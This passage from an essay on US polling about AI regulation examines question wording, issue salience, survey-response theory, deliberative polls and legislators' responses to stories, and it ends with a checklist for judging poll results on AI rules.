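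A survey already under way when news breaks offers a better test, because researchers can compare people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. Annenberg interviewed 652 people in late June and another 668 in July. If a major incident had become public between the two rounds, the comparison would have had a margin of error of about 7 points, enough to detect a large shift in opinion but not a modest one.

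### How much voters care

Events may change how much people care about AI more than they change what people think of it. Navigator asks respondents to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. Most of the rise came after the break-in, in months when Quinnipiac's question showed no change. It also came during a midterm election campaign, which is an equally plausible cause.

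Even at 21%, AI was level with crime and taxes and far behind inflation, which 61% chose. Much higher figures come from questions that don't make people choose between issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a May Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) found that 81% thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

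Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely name it as a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction made AI a top-two issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The title's "don't care" overstates this result, since these voters may see no candidate who would act on the risk, or may have more immediate concerns, such as paying the rent.

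Whether support for regulation affects elections depends on how many people on each side would change their vote over it. If 5% of the 66% who want more regulation would do so, and 25% of the 12% who want less, the two groups would make up 3.3% and 3.0% of the electorate. A majority of more than five to one would then bring almost no electoral advantage. Polls that record only support or opposition don't measure how many people would change their vote. Bores lost his race for Congress, but this is weak evidence of how voters weigh AI, because it was a single contest with heavy opposition from industry and many other issues.

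Studies that connect people's answers about AI regulation to how they voted are hard to find. Battiston and colleagues came closest to observing political action with their petitions, and few of the people who promised to sign did so.

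## What a policymaker can infer from such polls

A legislator deciding how to vote on an AI bill usually has a few published percentages and no time to commission an experiment. How much weight she should give those percentages depends on how people arrive at their answers. Some political scientists think respondents make up an answer on the spot, while others think the errors cancel out in a large sample. James Fishkin advises asking people again after they have studied the issue.

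### Answers made up on the spot

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people don't have ready-made opinions as specific as the questions pollsters ask. They instead have considerations on both sides of an issue, and answer from the ones that come to mind. Which considerations come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what the questionnaire and recent events have brought up.

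This would explain why answers are unstable. When interviewers put the same questions to the same Americans in January and June 1980, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. It would also explain why, in a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters.

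People also have mixed considerations about AI. In a February 2024 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, 3,610 registered voters read arguments for and against requiring AI programs to pass a test before they help decide on loans, benefits or medical cover. The story of a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud convinced 87%, and a warning that federal officials would build their own bias into the tests convinced 66%. If every respondent judged both arguments, at least $0.87 + 0.66 - 1 = 53\%$ found both convincing, so most voters had a reason to answer either way.

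Larry Bartels argued from framing effects that people have attitudes but often lack the definite policy preferences that governments are supposed to follow. If he is right, TechNet's 71% support for a single national AI policy and the Institute for Family Studies' 19% support for blocking state rules would both reflect how the questions were worded, and a legislator could ignore them.

Other researchers reply that people do have stable attitudes, but vague questions make them hard to report accurately. Zaller and Feldman object that this "measurement error" makes up half or more of the variation in typical answers, and that nobody has explained what it consists of.

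But even if Zaller and Feldman are right, polls can still be informative. Suppose each person answers from a single consideration, and a share $q$ of everyone's considerations favour a rule. The chance that someone gives the same answer twice is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is only 52% when $q$ is 0.6. Support in a large sample would nonetheless be about 60% both times. If a pollster's wording then makes an objection come to mind first for a share $s$ of respondents, support falls to $q(1-s)$, and the rule loses its majority when

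$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

The wording has to influence 17% of respondents to do this when $q$ is 0.6, and 37.5% when $q$ is 0.8. Answers made up on the spot are therefore most misleading when the public is closely divided, and a large majority can persist despite a good deal of suggestive wording.

### Totals that barely move

In *The Rational Public* (1992), a book on decades of American polling, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that aggregate public opinion is mostly stable, and that when it changes, it is usually responding understandably to events and new information.

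Zaller and Feldman's own data show that overall opinion can stay fairly stable while individual answers fluctuate. Half of their respondents changed their answer about relations with Russia, yet the share who wanted to cooperate went from 41% to 43%, and the share who wanted to get tougher went from 33% to 29%.

The Program for Public Consultation repeated its AI survey in the summer of 2025. Overall support for three rules on decision-making programs hardly changed, but support within each party did.

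| Proposal | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use | 81% | 79% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| Government audits | 77% | 78% | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data on request | 72% | 74% | 67% | 77% | 81% | 76% |

Republicans became more favourable and Democrats less so after a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. A likely reason is that people trust a government test more when their own party is in charge of it. The samples also differed (registered voters in the first survey, all adults in the second), but the pattern is the same for all three rules. A senator with mostly Republican voters could not have seen these shifts in the national total. *How New Issues Become Polarized* notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan,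 and asks whether that will last. If it doesn't, stable totals will become a poorer guide to what either party's voters want.

A stable total also doesn't prove that the wording was neutral, because a suggestive sentence can push answers in the same direction every time a pollster uses it. For instance, before respondents rated the 2024 proposals, they read that there was evidence of these programs breaking regulations, making biased decisions and being hacked. Page and Shapiro's argument therefore justifies trusting the direction of opinion more than the exact percentage, and only when differently worded questions produce similar results.

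### Opinion after evidence and argument

Fishkin thinks that ordinary polls measure the wrong thing, because most people have had little reason to study the question. In the 1980s he developed the deliberative poll, which *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes. Researchers survey a random sample. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if everyone had the time and help to consider an issue properly.

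Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, including Fishkin, held such a poll in Norway in 2022, reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024). They asked whether the government should use AI in deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. The supplementary material gives average support on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, for 118 people who deliberated and 89 in a control group.

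| Use of AI | Deliberators before | Deliberators after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Relative to the control group, support for each use rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points, and chance can't easily explain any of the three increases. On parole, the average moved from mild opposition to mild support. Participants also rated their knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale.

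A larger event had a similar result. In October 2023 Meta sponsored a deliberation on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants in four countries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points in both countries, so participants didn't simply become less critical.

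These changes are for the deliberators alone, without comparison to the control group. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose, from 59.5% to 71.3%, so some of them apparently tried one between the two surveys. That experience may have improved their view of AI as much as the discussions did.

Neither event included a question on whether governments should restrict AI companies. The closest figure comes from a 2024 deliberation among 430 first-time American voters, in which support for a federal role in preventing the sale or use of biased algorithms rose from 48.6% to 54.5% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data*, 2024). If each person's two answers correlate at 0.5, the interval for that rise is about 1 to 11 points. Support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 62% to 48%, and opposition to banning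 new petrol and diesel cars rose from 45% to 59%, so deliberation didn't make participants keener on government action in general.

People who learn more about AI may come to like some of its uses better and still want rules for it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a November 2025 deliberation about AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but open to them if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. This is weaker evidence of support for regulation than it may seem, because a company can add an approval step without any law, and companies including Meta and Microsoft helped organise the event.

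### Objections to deliberation

People who spend a weekend discussing AI are unusual. In Norway, 207 people took part out of a random sample of 24,001, and 61% of the participants had a higher education, compared with 37% of the full sample. For the Meta event, a third of the Americans interviewed were interested and 41% of those invited turned up, so only about one in seven of those interviewed would have come if Meta had invited everyone who was interested. Chang and colleagues weighted their results by traits such as age and education and consider them generalisable to each country's population. But weighting can't correct for curiosity about AI, which probably affects how people respond to a weekend learning about it.

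The organisers also choose the topics and write the briefings, which can reintroduce framing. Outside experts usually vet the materials, which helps prevent false or one-sided claims but doesn't settle whether a briefing on AI should begin with medical advances or with wrongful accusations of fraud.

Participants may also follow the group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that support voiced in discussion strongly predicted how a group's opinion would shift. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when they offered new arguments. This looks more like persuasion by good reasons than simple conformity, but the study measured correlations, and speakers in a group that was already changing its mind might have found better reasons to offer.

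Even a perfect deliberation shows only what the public would think after reading a briefing and discussing the issue. The voters who will judge the legislator haven't done this, and some will object to a rule that they would have accepted after a weekend's discussion. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a solution that Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman once proposed, a "Deliberation Day" on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election. It would be a massive undertaking and would probably require legislation.

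Officials may also ignore the results. Leighninger (2026) writes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* that technically excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that "quietly go nowhere". An assembly is more likely to affect policy when the body that convened it can act on its advice. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can adopt many of these itself, whereas a county assembly on licensing AI developers could only petition Congress.

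A deliberative poll is best at showing a legislator which objections fade once people understand a proposal and which remain, but it is a poor forecast of how voters will react next month.

### Officials respond to stories too

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes how advocates compete to get policymakers themselves to see AI mainly as an economic, geopolitical or ethical issue.

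Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, tested what gets legislators' attention. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, randomly assigning each legislator one of six messages. Every message invited legislators to a webinar on AI. Some also told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition with China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control message otherwise only introduced the think tank and linked to its website.

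Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and were at least as effective as expert information. Messages about social and ethical issues were as effective as those about the economy and geopolitics, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators in states without AI laws engaged more, as did those in well-resourced legislatures.

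The 30% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% of legislators to 13%, or from 2% to 2.6%. Part of it may come from the control email, which gave readers less about AI to click on. Staff may also have done some of the clicking. Most important, the experiment shows that officials are as drawn to stories as to fact sheets, but it doesn't show that stories change their votes, since people can open a story without being persuaded by it. Coppock and colleagues' op-eds are better evidence that officials can be persuaded, because they also shifted opinion among congressional staff and other policy professionals.

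Support for government regulation of AI also rose quickly among local US officials, from 56% in spring 2022 to 74% in spring 2023, an increase of 18 points (interval roughly 12 to 24). *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports these figures from surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in the first year and 504 in the second. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, but by 2023 a majority of Republicans also supported regulation. Officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, along with some benefits for innovation.

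ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but so did much other news about AI, and no control group was possible. Officials may have learned from seeing the technology or reacted to the same headlines as everyone else. Since 52% of them felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, many probably depend on a well-chosen story or poll figure as much as their voters do.

### How to read a poll on an AI rule

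A legislator or her staff can check a headline result in an hour or so:

1. Find the exact question, the answer options and anything respondents read beforehand. If the pollster hasn't published them, set the figure aside.
2. Collect results on the same rule from questions with different wording, preferably including one from an organisation that would have liked a different answer.
3. Write down the lowest and highest results, treating undecided respondents the same way in each.
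4. See whether the larger side changes from one version to another.
5. Look for a version that names a cost supporters would really mind, and one that offers an alternative the legislature might actually pass.
6. Check how many people rank the issue among their priorities, who paid for the poll and what that sponsor wants.

For the fourth step, it helps to compute the margin in each version $k$,

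$$m_k = \text{support}_k - \text{opposition}_k$$

and look at the smallest one. If it is clearly above zero, the claim has survived every wording anyone has published. A fair wording that nobody has tried might still overturn it, because pollsters don't draw their questions at random from all the reasonable ones. The fewer the versions, and the more alike their sponsors, the less the smallest margin proves.

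### Safeguards and data centres

The polls support the claim that the public wants required safeguards on AI, including safety tests, independent standards and formal reviews before release. In all eight versions the AI Policy Institute tested, support was at least 59% and exceeded opposition by at least 18 points. The Program for Public Consultation's finding of 79% support for government tests is particularly useful because respondents had first read that such caution would cost money and hurt innovation. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, but Rasmussen's self-funded poll also found majority support for regulating AI.

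The evidence of public support for AI oversight is weakest when oversight has downsides. Politico's respondents were split when slowing down meant potentially falling behind other countries, and few pollsters have asked about higher prices or delayed medicines. Only about a fifth of Americans put AI among their top five issues. A legislator can therefore say that most Americans want AI companies to meet some required safety checks, but not that they would accept trade-offs to get them or base their vote on the issue.

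Polls don't clearly show that the public wants data centres banned, because most of the questions behind that claim ask about a data centre in the respondent's own area. Someone can oppose one nearby and be happy for another county to have it. The result also depends on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, refusing a local data centre won by 36 points when the alternative was one without AI-specific rules, but lost by 9 when the alternative came with guardrails. Opposition has also been rising quickly, so a figure from last winter may already be out of date.

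The finding that 57% would refuse an unregulated data centre is still useful, but how useful depends on the options open to the decision-maker. A county council that can only approve or reject an application, without attaching conditions, should give that figure more weight than a state legislature that can write the conditions itself.

The claim about required safeguards is easier to defend in this comparison because it is vaguer. It would be harder to defend if it named the agency, the test and the penalty. Support for safeguards in general may not carry over to a specific bill, so a legislator who has one should put it through the six steps.

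### What polls can't settle

Majority support doesn't make a rule lawful. In the 2024 survey, 68% were convinced by the argument that the Constitution doesn't let the government search a company's AI programs whenever it likes, but a court would decide whether that is correct. Majority opinion also doesn't settle what a government owes to the people who lose out. If a lending program wrongly rejects a small group of applicants, their claim to fair treatment doesn't depend on how many others are worried about it.

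Polls also don't show whether a rule would work. In the same survey, 79% were convinced that tests and audits would miss some problems because they look only at a program's outputs, and 81% supported compulsory testing anyway. The two answers are compatible, since an imperfect test may be better than none. But a legislator can't learn from either answer how many faulty programs the tests would catch, or how many sound ones they would hold up. A regulator could find out by running the proposed tests on a mix of programs, some with known faults and some without, and counting the mistakes.
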